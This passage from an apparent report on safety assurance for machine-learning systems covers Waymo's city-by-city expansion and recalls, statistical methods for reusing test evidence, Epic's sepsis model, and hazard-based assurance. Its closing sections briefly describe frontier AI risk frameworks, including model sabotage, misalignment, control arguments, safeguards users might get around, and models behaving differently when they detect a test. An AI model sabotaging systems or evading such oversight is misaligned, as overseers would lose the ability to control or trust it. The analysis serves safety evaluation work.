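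Scenario tests cover only part of what could go wrong, and Waymo uses other methods to examine sensor failures, for example. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to establish that a car is ready. Waymo uses twelve criteria, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the criteria require strong performance suited to the use and the locations. Waymo therefore has to revisit at least part of the decision to deploy when it enters a new city, even if the software is the same.

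### From one city to fourteen

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. California let it test with a safety driver in September 2014 and without one in October 2018, at first only in Mountain View and three nearby towns, according to the permit history in Feedbagel's *Waymo's Approved Driverless Testing Areas in California*. Its first public driverless service opened in the Phoenix suburbs in 2020. The table shows how long Waymo drove without anyone at the wheel in each area before public service began.

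| Area | Driverless testing begins | Public service begins | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix suburbs | November 2017 | October 2020 | 35 months |
| San Francisco | March 2022 | August 2023 (paid rides) | 17 months |
| Dallas and Houston | Late 2025 | February 2026 (by invitation) | 2 to 3 months |
| Denver, San Diego and Tampa | July 2026 or later | September 2026 (gradual) | Under 2 months |

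*Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that the last three cities brought Waymo's service to 14. Waymo opened the service to everyone in Dallas and Houston in August 2026, six months after the first invited riders began using it there.

Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes the method the company uses in every new city. Waymo compares its driving there with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities, adjusts the software where necessary and validates the result. It says that the local differences are "becoming fewer with every city". This is plausible, since a car that has learned to handle double-parked trucks in San Francisco doesn't have to learn this again in Houston. But Waymo doesn't report how many differences it finds, and even a simple count, such as new scenarios per city, would be a much better indication of how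 much work remains.

The table also overstates the decline in effort. It leaves out the earlier stages, when human specialists drive a small fleet in each new city. San Diego was among the first stops of a tour that began in early 2025 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Road Trip Visiting 10+ Cities in 2025*, 2025), so about 20 months passed between that visit and public service. Permits also affect the dates, since California approved San Diego and Sacramento only in August 2026 (Campbell, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*, 2026). Waymo also has far more cars, money and staff than in 2017, and it can prepare several cities at once. The calendar time per city has clearly fallen, and the effort per city probably has too, but by an unknown amount.

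Every city still requires some work. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the company uses detailed maps to give validation a head start, so someone has to map each service area and keep the map current. The amount of work depends mostly on the area's size and how often its streets change.

Waymo says it has replaced many specialized networks with fewer, larger ones. If assurance effort rose with parameter count, each expansion should have taken longer, but Waymo entered new cities faster. This is weak evidence because so much else changed at the same time, but it suggests that a company can use larger models and still enter cities quickly.

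### New conditions and new places

Waymo took much longer to expand onto freeways than to add another city. It began driverless freeway trips for its employees in Phoenix in January 2024 and offered them to some public riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area 22 months later, in November 2025. It had already been carrying passengers on the surrounding streets for years. A freeway normally has no pedestrians or cross traffic, but high speeds leave less time to react and make crashes more severe.

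High speeds also make the evidence harder to produce. Kusano and colleagues note that some fast scenarios are too dangerous to stage on a test track, so engineers have to create them entirely in simulation. They then have to show that the simulated sensor data is realistic enough to trust. The team expected to rely even more on simulation for heavy trucks on highways, partly because the movable dummy vehicles used on tracks can't go fast enough. Expanding to new conditions can therefore require new kinds of tests as well as more tests.

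CleanTechnica predicted in *Boom — Waymo Takes The Freeway* (2025) that freeway driving would spread much faster to later cities, presumably from the day each one opened. But when Waymo opened Dallas to everyone in August 2026, it had not yet begun driverless testing on the city's freeways, which it described as the final step before offering them to riders. By November, Waymo offered freeway service in five of its 13 operating areas. Experience with freeways elsewhere may have shortened the work in Dallas, but the city still needed its own testing.

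Airports are a smaller addition to the operating domain. They have crowded curbs, luggage and confusing lanes, and their owners usually issue their own permits. Waymo was testing driverless cars at Dallas Love Field's terminals when the rest of its Dallas service was already open.

Snow affects sensors, braking and the visibility of lane markings at once. Waymo trained in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York before opening in Denver, Quartz (2026) reported. It could collect this evidence outside Denver because the relevant condition was the weather. The same work should help in other snowy cities, so the effort is attributable more to snow than to Denver. However, Denver's public service opened in September, so the opening provides little evidence of how the cars will perform with paying passengers in winter.

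New vehicles also multiply the assurance work. Waymo's sixth-generation system runs on a van called the Ojai and on the Hyundai IONIQ 5. The software is largely the same, but the sensors sit in different places and the vehicles brake and turn differently. In July 2026 the IONIQ 5 was still driving with a specialist on board, even though Waymo was running other vehicles without one in more than ten cities. The Ojai became available to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August, according to Washenko (2026), *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*. If every vehicle needed a separate evaluation in every city, three vehicles and 14 cities would require 42 evaluations. Waymo can avoid most of these if it can show that the vehicle doesn't change how the software handles a particular city.

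Expanding to another country changes the traffic laws, signs and customs a vehicle must handle, as well as the streets. Waymo plans to operate in London, Munich and Singapore, and hopes to carry its first riders in Toronto in 2028, CleanTechnica reported. Its cars were about to appear on Toronto's streets at the time, so the company was allowing well over a year between the first test cars and public riders, compared with about 12 months in Denver. Toronto also has hard winters and a different regulator, so the extra time can't be attributed to the change of country alone.

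The dates suggest that Waymo puts far more effort into handling an unfamiliar condition than into adding another place with familiar ones. The comparison is inexact because Waymo chose the order of its expansion and took the easier steps first. The remaining cities may have more unfamiliar conditions.

### Failures in a single condition

Public records of failures suggest the same thing. In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars after at least 13 instances of driving into closed highway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that some had driven past ramp closure signs. Waymo paused its freeway service and updated the software, according to Miller's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway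 work zones* (2026).

The company later returned to freeways, but the incidents continued. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from the state's highways, citing an "imminent hazard" (Focal News, *Waymo Halts Freeway Robotaxi Service Nationwide After California Regulator Flags 'Imminent Hazard'*, 2026). The ban came after both the recall and further software changes (Slashdot, *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all its US markets (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026) but continued service on ordinary streets.

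Waymo's cars must have passed many roadworks on city streets, and they had carried passengers on freeways for seven months before the recall. The problem came from the combination of freeways and roadworks, which separate tests of each could have missed. The first fix also shows that a company may have to gather the same evidence more than once. If the tests supporting the June update had represented closed ramps and work zones well enough, they should have exposed the failures that followed.

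In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses stopped to let children on or off. The Austin school district counted about 20 incidents in a few months, at least five of them after Waymo had updated its software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while the buses were running, but Waymo declined. Agreeing would have narrowed the cars' operating domain for a few hours a day and given the company time to test a better fix.

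Later that month, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars asked at once that replies were delayed, leaving cars stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it the next day. It said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections on the day of the failure, and it began adding information about power failures to the software so that the cars could act with less help.

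A scenario test with one car at one dark intersection would probably have succeeded. The failure depended on how many cars needed help at once, so fleet size was one of the conditions. Adding cars in the same city can therefore require new evidence, even if the software, streets and weather stay the same.

The number of cars in a recall is a poor guide to the re-testing effort, because Waymo can test one software version and install it on the whole fleet. Shared software means that a fix for Austin's school buses also helps in Atlanta, but also that the construction-zone fault led Waymo to recall nearly all its US cars, including those in cities without freeway service. Lost service is more visible than re-testing effort. The power failure interrupted service for about a day in one city, while the construction zones led to two national pauses within six months.

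### Drivers that learn end to end

Some competitors claim that they need little preparation to drive in new places. They use end-to-end learning, in which one network turns camera images and other sensor data directly into a driving path or controls. These companies don't need a detailed map of each city or separate rules for its peculiarities.

The British company Wayve reported in 2025 that about 500 hours of American driving data, gathered over eight weeks, raised its system's performance in the United States to the level it had reached in Britain. Tesla released its driver-assistance system in China in February 2025. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company had used publicly available videos of Chinese roads for training because it couldn't freely move data between China and the United States.

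Such results are good evidence that a network can learn to drive in a new country with little additional training data, but not that it drives there safely enough to go unsupervised. Suppose all 500 of Wayve's hours had been used for testing instead of training, at an average of 20 miles per hour, and nothing went wrong. By the zero-failure rule, those 10,000 miles would support a claim of fewer than one failure in about 3,300 miles. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, American drivers have a reported crash about once in 526,000 miles. Showing that the network matches that rate would take about 1.6 million miles without a crash, however few hours of training it needed.

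In both cases a driver was watching the road, ready to take over. The driver supplies much of the safety, so a regulator can approve the car and driver together on far less evidence than a driverless car would need.

Waymo makes a similar argument. It calls the path from driver assistance to full autonomy a "false summit", which Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* interprets as a criticism of Tesla. Waymo adds that some problems appear only when no human is supervising, because a supervisor may unconsciously compensate for them. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, says that even the best models with trillions of parameters hallucinate. Waymo has an interest in this view because it has spent many years and a great deal of money on the slower method. But the mileage calculation supports its distinction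 between learning to drive and showing that the driving is safe.

Waymo's design shifts some of the assurance burden to an independent system that checks each path the main software proposes against the limits of physics and traffic law, and can stop the car from taking a dangerous one. If this checker works the same way everywhere, Waymo can reuse much of its evidence about it in a new city, though traffic law differs between countries. The checker also needs evidence of its own because Waymo describes it as AI-based too.

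### What the rules require when the domain changes

The main standards for self-driving cars tie the safety evidence to the operational design domain (ODD), so a company that enlarges the domain has to revisit the evidence. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires the developer to provide a safety case covering the stated ODD and to keep it up to date as the product and its environment change. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, cite the view that UL 4600 can be read as building development around the safety case, but find that many carmakers leave the argument until just before release, which can force them to redesign much of it. A company that expands its domain every few months would struggle to do that each time.

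Among the ISO 3450x standards for testing, ISO 34501 defines terms, ISO 34502 sets out how to evaluate safety with scenarios, and ISO 34503 gives a standard way to describe an ODD. Kusano and colleagues explain that under ISO 34502 a developer can either set a maximum rate of dangerous behavior or require the car to avoid any accident that a competent and careful driver would avoid. If the mix of conditions changes, the developer has to show again that the car stays below the maximum rate. The comparison with a careful driver carries over more easily, but only if the developer has found the new scenarios to apply it to.

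*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing the ODD as a file that software can check. Engineers would record each change with its reasons and approvals, then analyze how it affects safety. They could also link entries to test cases, so that when they raise the speed limit or add a new type of lane, they can find the tests that need attention.

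Government rules are less uniform. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) compares the European Union's regulation on fully automated vehicles, 2022/1426, with UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. Both use human driving as the baseline. The EU regulation ties its acceptance criteria to the system's operational design domain (ODD), but the UN regulation doesn't mention the ODD in its criteria. Under the UN regulation, a manufacturer could therefore use average human driving across all roads as the baseline, even if its car operates mainly on the safest ones.

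A broader UN regulation on automated driving has been in preparation for several years. A UN working party agreed on a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's forum for vehicle rules, with a vote planned for June. The draft combines a safety case and an audit of the company's safety management with physical tests and monitoring in service. As with other UN approvals, a manufacturer that changes an approved system has to notify the authority, which decides whether the change requires more tests.

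The number of changed ODD entries is still not a good measure of the work. In Skoglund and colleagues' template, the direction of travel is a single field with two possible values, left-hand or right-hand. If Waymo used this template, moving from San Francisco to London would change that one field, but its engineers would have to reconsider nearly every scenario that involves a turn, a junction or an oncoming car.

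## Reusing evidence for a new context or a new version

A company that has tested a network in one context would like to reuse those results in the next. If it can't, assuring the network in ten contexts takes ten times as much work as in one. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems in many industries, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. They find this too strict, since small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability, but concede that it is hard to say how much to discount the old evidence.

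### A second airport that is 90% familiar

Suppose the runway-debris detector has passed its tests at one airport, and a second airport needs evidence that the detector will be wrong on fewer than 1 in 10,000 images there. About 90% of those images will show familiar conditions, and the other 10% will show snow, which the detector has never been tested in. Starting again would take 30,000 tests under the zero-failure rule.

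The developers could instead divide up the errors they are allowed. The claim permits ten errors in 100,000 images, and they might reserve five for the 10,000 images with snow. The limit for snow is then 1 error in 2,000, and showing with 95% confidence that the network meets it takes only about 6,000 test images with snow and no errors.

The saving depends on how much old evidence there is. The 90,000 familiar images are allowed the other five errors, or 1 in 18,000, and supporting that limit takes 54,000 tests without an error. If the developers stopped at 30,000, their old tests support a limit of only nine errors in those 90,000 images. That leaves one error for the snow images, which takes 30,000 snow tests to support, so reusing the old evidence saves nothing. Also, if the two claims are each supported at 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that both are true is only 90%.

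Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, give a better rule, which they developed for nuclear protection systems. If a system has passed every test in every condition, then with confidence 1 − α:

failure rate ≤ ln(1/α) × the largest value of (share of use / number of tests)

With 27,000 familiar tests and 3,000 snow tests, both conditions give 1/30,000, and the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The rule needs fewer tests than dividing up the errors because a detector over the limit would have to pass both sets by luck, and the two chances multiply. Dividing up the errors requires more tests because it assumes the worst about both sets at once.

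| Method | Old tests | New tests |
|---|---|---|
| Start again | 0 | 30,000 |
| Reserve half the errors for snow | 54,000 | 6,000 |
| Separate claims with fewer old tests | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Bishop and Povyakalo's rule | 27,000 | 3,000 |

Under this rule, the number of new tests for each airport is 30,000 multiplied by its unfamiliar share. If nine more airports each had a different unfamiliar 10%, all ten would need 57,000 tests instead of 300,000. If the unfamiliar 10% were snow at each of the nine, they could share the same 3,000 snow tests, and the total would be 33,000. An airport that required fewer than 1 error in 10,000 during snow would still need 30,000 snow tests.

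The shortcut assumes that familiar conditions are the same in the new place. A different camera height or runway paint could make the detector worse in dry daylight, and the old tests wouldn't show it. The network also has to be the same. The developers need the right share for snow, because if it turns out to be 20%, the 3,000 tests support only 1 error in 5,000. They also need records detailed enough to sort old tests by condition. Salako and Muhammad point out that companies often collect operational data for other purposes, so the details an assessor needs may be missing.

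### When the mix of conditions changes

Sometimes a new context has the same conditions as the old one, but in different proportions. In an earlier example, an airport extended its hours, and the share of night images rose from 1% to 20%. Suppose the detector had passed 30,000 tests in the old proportions, 300 of them on night images.

Statisticians often handle this with importance weighting. Each old test gets a weight equal to its condition's share of the new use divided by its share of the tests. That is 0.81 for a day image and 20 for a night image. The average of the weighted errors estimates the new error rate. Because a few heavily weighted tests now dominate the average, it is less precise than the number of tests suggests. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size:

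effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here the effective sample size is about 6,500. Using that number in the zero-failure rule would give fewer than 1 error in 2,200, which is too optimistic because the 300 night tests can't rule out an error rate of 1% at night, or 1 error in 500 overall. Bishop and Povyakalo's rule gives 1 in 500, because it divides the number of tests by the largest weight, 20, leaving 1,500 "relevant" tests. The effective sample size describes the precision of an average when errors vary about equally across conditions, whereas Bishop and Povyakalo allow for all the errors being in the worst condition. Neither method works for a condition that has no tests, because calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero.

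Evidence weakens most when rare conditions become more common. In one of Bishop and Povyakalo's examples, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, but only six tests belong to the rarest class. If that class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of use, the bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. Another 300 tests of that class would have kept the bound to about 1 in 450, with only 10% more testing overall. Developers who expect to expand a system's use can therefore protect their evidence with little extra testing by testing rare conditions more than current use requires.

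Evidence also transfers well from a harder environment to an easier one. Salako and colleagues describe tests that deliberately include a higher share of difficult cases than ordinary use does. If the failure rate within each kind of case stays the same, the system will have a lower overall failure rate in ordinary use. The developers still have to know which cases are difficult, and for a neural network they may guess wrong.

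*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) describes another option for ordinary code, which is to adjust a program's reliability bound according to how often the new use runs each segment. This method doesn't work for a neural network, because every input runs the same code.

### From one city to another

An assessor who cannot list the conditions that differ between two cities may still have good reason to think the second is no harder. Salako and colleagues built this belief into conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst case consistent with what the assessor believes.

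In their example, a self-driving car has driven in city A without a death and is about to move to city B. The assessor is 90% sure that in each city the car causes at most one death per 10 billion miles, and 95% sure that B is no worse than A. The claim is that the rate in B is at most one death per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence. The table applies their formula to these figures.

| Fatality-free miles in A | Fatality-free miles still needed in B |
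|---|---|
| 0 | 81 million |
| 75 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

Without any reference to city A, the claim would take about 75 million miles in B. A moderate record in A greatly reduces the miles needed in B, but an enormous one increases them, because the stated beliefs leave a 5% chance that B is worse than A. In the worst case, A is nearly perfect and B is just over the limit, and each clean mile in A makes a nearly perfect A more likely. An assessor with evidence against this combination could add that as another belief. If the assessor were 99% sure that B is no worse, about 91 million miles in A would be enough without any in B. The amount of driving needed in B would then depend mostly on how well someone can defend the 99%.

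Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply a similar method to one car in one city as driving moves from winter to summer. They are 90% confident that the car performs no worse in summer, because difficult scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of driving. That drop supports their belief, but they don't derive the 90% from it. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and each additional winter scenario adds less.

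If the system and its conditions don't change, earlier safe use can directly support more use. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, consider a regulator who wants 90% confidence that a test fleet will have no accident, and who starts 80% sure that its accident rate is very low. Each accident-free vehicle-month then justifies three more. One car could drive for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. After 13 accident-free vehicle-months, the nine cars could continue for another 4.3 months. The regulator would lose this confidence after a single accident. The calculation also doesn't cover a new city or a software update unless someone can show that the change does no harm.

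### The first flight of Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on June 4, 1996. It used software from Ariane 4 to work out its position and orientation. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), one function in that software aligned the instruments before launch and kept running during the first part of the flight. On Ariane 4, this allowed a quick restart after a late halt in the countdown, but it served no purpose on Ariane 5.

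The function converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value never came close to that limit. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, and the value overflowed. The backup unit couldn't take over because it ran the same software and had failed in the same way moments earlier.

Ariane 4's record contained no tests at these speeds, so another hundred successful flights would have added no evidence about them. Engineers had already identified seven conversions that could overflow and had left three unprotected, partly because they expected those values to stay small. They did not check those values against Ariane 5's planned trajectory, although doing so would have taken fairly little work. The European Space Agency's summary, *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996), attributes the failure to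 errors in specification and design as well as inadequate analysis and testing. The remedies in the agency's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* include complete system tests with realistic input data.

A neural network also depends on the range of its training inputs, but it contains no list of conversions for an engineer to check. Its developers have to find the corresponding limits from the operational design domain (ODD) and from tests.

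### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model in 2018 that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Researchers usually score such models by AUROC, the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5, and Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues measured 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital, where the model missed two-thirds of sepsis patients while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

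Michigan's result wasn't unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports an average of 0.65 for the model across studies covering more than 900,000 patients. Results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so one hospital's result would have been a poor predictor of another's.

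The second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model, released in 2022, can be fine-tuned on each hospital's records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 visits at four health systems.

| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
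| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the developer's figures, 0.83 to 0.86, predicted the AUROC fairly well, but the alert threshold did not transfer. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have missed many more cases than it did at 14. Wong and colleagues recommend that every institution validate the model locally.

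The amount of data this takes depends on how common sepsis is. Measuring a 60% catch rate to within three percentage points requires about 1,000 sepsis cases. At the rates in the study, Michigan would need about 25,000 visits, or three months of data, and MetroHealth would need about 57,000, or seven months. A small hospital might need years. Staff time probably grows much more slowly than the number of visits, because the study identified sepsis by applying fixed criteria to existing records. Most of the work is extracting and checking the data, which each institution has to set up for itself.

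The total number of validations also depends on what counts as a context. Epic says that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals use the second version, so validating it at each hospital would take almost eight times as many validations as validating it once per organization. Emory's figures, for example, combine six hospitals that may differ from one another.

### New versions

Fine-tuning also gives each hospital a different version of the model. For conventional software, engineers use impact analysis to limit the assurance work a new version needs. They follow the recorded traces from the changed lines to the requirements and tests those lines affect, and check for effects through shared data or timing. If a change touches 12 of a program's 1,300 requirements, they can usually keep most of the evidence for the rest.

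Retraining a network normally changes every parameter a little, so developers who add snow images to the training data can't assume that the detector still finds bolts on dry concrete. Its average accuracy may improve while it starts to fail on images it used to get right. The old test results, and any proofs about the old weights, no longer apply to the retrained network.

Much of the work behind those results can be reused, however, including the ODD, the requirements, the test images and their labels. In regression testing, developers run the old tests on the new version and look for answers that have become worse. Labeling 30,000 images took about 500 hours in the earlier example, but running the new version on them takes only computing time. Testing a new version in an old context can therefore take much less work than testing an old version in a new context, which needs new images and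 new labels. The advantage is smaller for a language model that writes free text, because even a harmless update can reword most of its answers and someone has to judge them again.

A test set reused across several versions must be larger than one used for a single version. If the developers plan 12 monthly updates, learn only whether each version passes, and replace the test set after the first failure, they need about 55,000 test images to cover all 12 versions with 95% confidence. Using a new set for each version would take 360,000 images in total.

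Developers can also preserve evidence by leaving part of the system unchanged. Freezing a network's early layers and retraining only the last one changes fewer parameters, but it can still change any of the network's answers. Evidence is easier to preserve when the components are separate. The developers could keep the original detector for familiar conditions, train a second one for snow, and add a switch that chooses between them. They would then need new evidence for the snow detector and the switch, but the original detector's tests would still count.

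Keeping a safety monitor unchanged while the driving software is retrained preserves only part of the safety evidence. The monitor's own tests and proofs remain valid, but Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody can measure how well a monitor protects a particular vehicle without reference to that vehicle. If the retrained software makes different mistakes, the monitor may catch a smaller share of them.

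The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers get some updates authorized in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorized these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as the new version passes the agreed tests.

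The plan saves the work of negotiating and reviewing the method for every update, but the tests must be repeated because old results don't apply to new weights. It can also cover adaptations to individual sites, so the maker of a sepsis device could get approval to retrain it at each hospital and choose a local threshold, subject to a minimum AUROC and a maximum number of false alarms. The plan wouldn't cover a change in the device's intended use, for example from adults to newborns.

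## Counting hazards and safety arguments

A sepsis model used for newborns instead of adults still predicts sepsis, but its mistakes can cause different harm. Safety engineers would normally plan the assurance work for the new use from a list of hazards. Under this approach, a developer must provide evidence addressing each way the system can cause harm, and more evidence where the harm is more severe. Aviation's development assurance levels follow the same idea.

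### From a hazard to a requirement

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned component. Developers define the component's role, write its safety requirements, prepare data, train the model, verify it and install it. Before these stages, engineers must analyze the whole system, because a network's output causes harm only when something acts on it. They identify the hazards, work out how a wrong output could contribute to each one, and write requirements to control those contributions.

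One hazard for a self-driving car is hitting someone at a crossing. The table follows the guidance's example of how engineers might turn this hazard into something they can test.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Requirement for the component | From 50 meters away, identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position |
| Requirement for the model | Draw boxes around pedestrians that are at most 10% larger than necessary |
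| Performance | Locate features to within five pixels; detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 |
| Robustness | Work in all expected lighting and for people in any pose |

The number of requirements is a poor guide to how much testing they need. By the zero-failure rule, about 43 tests without an error support an accuracy of 0.93 at 95% confidence. The requirement about poses has no numerical target, so engineers have to decide which poses to test and how often the model may fail on each.

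Hawkins and colleagues also expect engineers to analyze the model's outputs for unforeseen failures and add them to the hazard analysis for the whole system. The list of hazards can therefore grow after the budget is set.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a component that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake, and reports that AMLAS produces 34 pieces of evidence. A network with a thousand times as many parameters would need the same 34. A network with more hazards would also need the same 34, but its requirements, test data and results would take more work.

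AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given. Engineers can derive them with a related eight-stage method, SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments). In SACE, engineers describe where the system will operate, look for hazardous scenarios there, decide how the system should stay safe, and write and verify requirements. They also plan for failures and for situations outside the intended environment.

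*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as a method for environments that are complex but known. It adapts the method to railway systems still at the concept stage, so that companies can judge whether a design is feasible before investing heavily. Engineers can start listing hazards before anyone has designed a network, which is an advantage of using hazards to estimate assurance effort.

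### Two networks of the same size

Suppose an airport uses two networks with ten million parameters each. One finds worn paint in photographs of the runway for the maintenance crew. The other is the debris detector, now connected to an aircraft's brakes. A mistake by the first network delays a repair, but a false alarm from the debris detector during takeoff could cause the aircraft to brake too late to stop on the runway.

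| Network | Mistake | Tolerable rate | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint inspector | Misses worn paint | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Debris detector | Misses debris | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 images with debris |
| Debris detector | Puts debris in the wrong place | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 images with debris |
| Debris detector | Brakes on a clear runway | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 images of clear runways |

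The same images can test whether the detector finds debris and whether it reports the debris in the right place. The detector therefore needs 330,000 tests, 1,100 times as many as the paint inspector. It has only three times as many hazards, so most of the difference comes from their severity.

Engineers can also make a hazard less severe without changing the network. AMLAS allows lighter requirements for a learned component if a conventional component or a person provides a backup. Suppose a simple interlock blocks automatic braking at high speed. A false alarm would then cause only a sudden stop while taxiing, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 might be tolerable. The detector would need 33,000 tests, and the developers would also have to assure the interlock by conventional methods.

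### The harms that frontier developers track

The largest AI companies also organize much of their safety evidence by type of harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has a section for each of four catastrophic risks:

- sabotage by a model with access to an organization's systems
- automated research and development (R&D) that speeds up technical progress dangerously
- help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
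- help with novel ones that could do far more damage

The August edition replaces sabotage with a broader heading, misalignment in high-stakes settings, and covers both kinds of weapon together. Misalignment means a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

OpenAI lists its categories in its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind lists its own in its Frontier Safety Framework. The table compares the 2025 versions of both documents with Anthropic's August report.

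| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, with nuclear and radiological |
| Cyberattacks | No separate category | Yes | Yes |
| AI that automates or speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misalignment | Yes | Some aspects, under research | Yes, as an early approach |
| Manipulation of people | No | No | Yes |

OpenAI tracked persuasion until April 2025, when it removed the category from its framework. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation five months later.

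### Why the cost jumps at a threshold

The evidence a developer needs for each of these harms depends on what the model can do. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), distinguish four kinds of argument, and expect developers to move down this list as models become more powerful:

- **Inability:** the model can't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** it can't do so given the measures that restrain it.
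- **Trustworthiness:** it could do great harm but behaves well.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

An inability argument rests mainly on capability tests. Testers give the model hard tasks, help it as much as a skilled user would, and show that it still fails. The same results cover many deployment contexts, because nobody can misuse an ability the model lacks. The tests may need repeating if someone fine-tunes the model or gives it better tools.

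Once the model passes the tests, this argument no longer works. To argue for control, developers have to show that the safeguards are in place wherever people can reach the model, and that determined users can't get around them. To argue for trustworthiness, they need evidence about what the model tends to do, including when it doesn't detect a test.

Anthropic's February report gives a rough idea of the difference. Some of its four risk sections are much longer than others, and parameter count can't explain why, because all four focus mainly on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6.

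| Risk | Main argument about Opus 4.6 | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Automated R&D | It is far from able to do this | 5 |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | It is not yet able to help enough | 7 |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Safeguards prevent misuse | 17 |
| Sabotage | It has no dangerous goals, its abilities are limited and people monitor it | 45 |

Page counts are a crude measure because Anthropic reports many of its capability tests in separate documents and a short section can be inadequate.

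The jump also appears within a single category. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic relied on training the model to avoid harmful answers and on a way for people to report vulnerabilities. For Opus 4.6, it added four measures that each need their own evidence: filters that check conversations as they happen, vetting of users exempt from the filters, rewards for finding ways around the filters, and controls against theft of the weights.

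Developers also have to keep that evidence up to date. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the filters, which Anthropic disclosed in August. Even if the filters had performed perfectly in every test, they would have given no protection in those conversations. A safeguard argument therefore has to cover each route to the model for as long as that route is open.

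### When limited ability is the main argument

Capability tests become less conclusive as a model approaches a threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried had solved. METR (2026) could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from these results, and would have needed to build more hard tasks to do so. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

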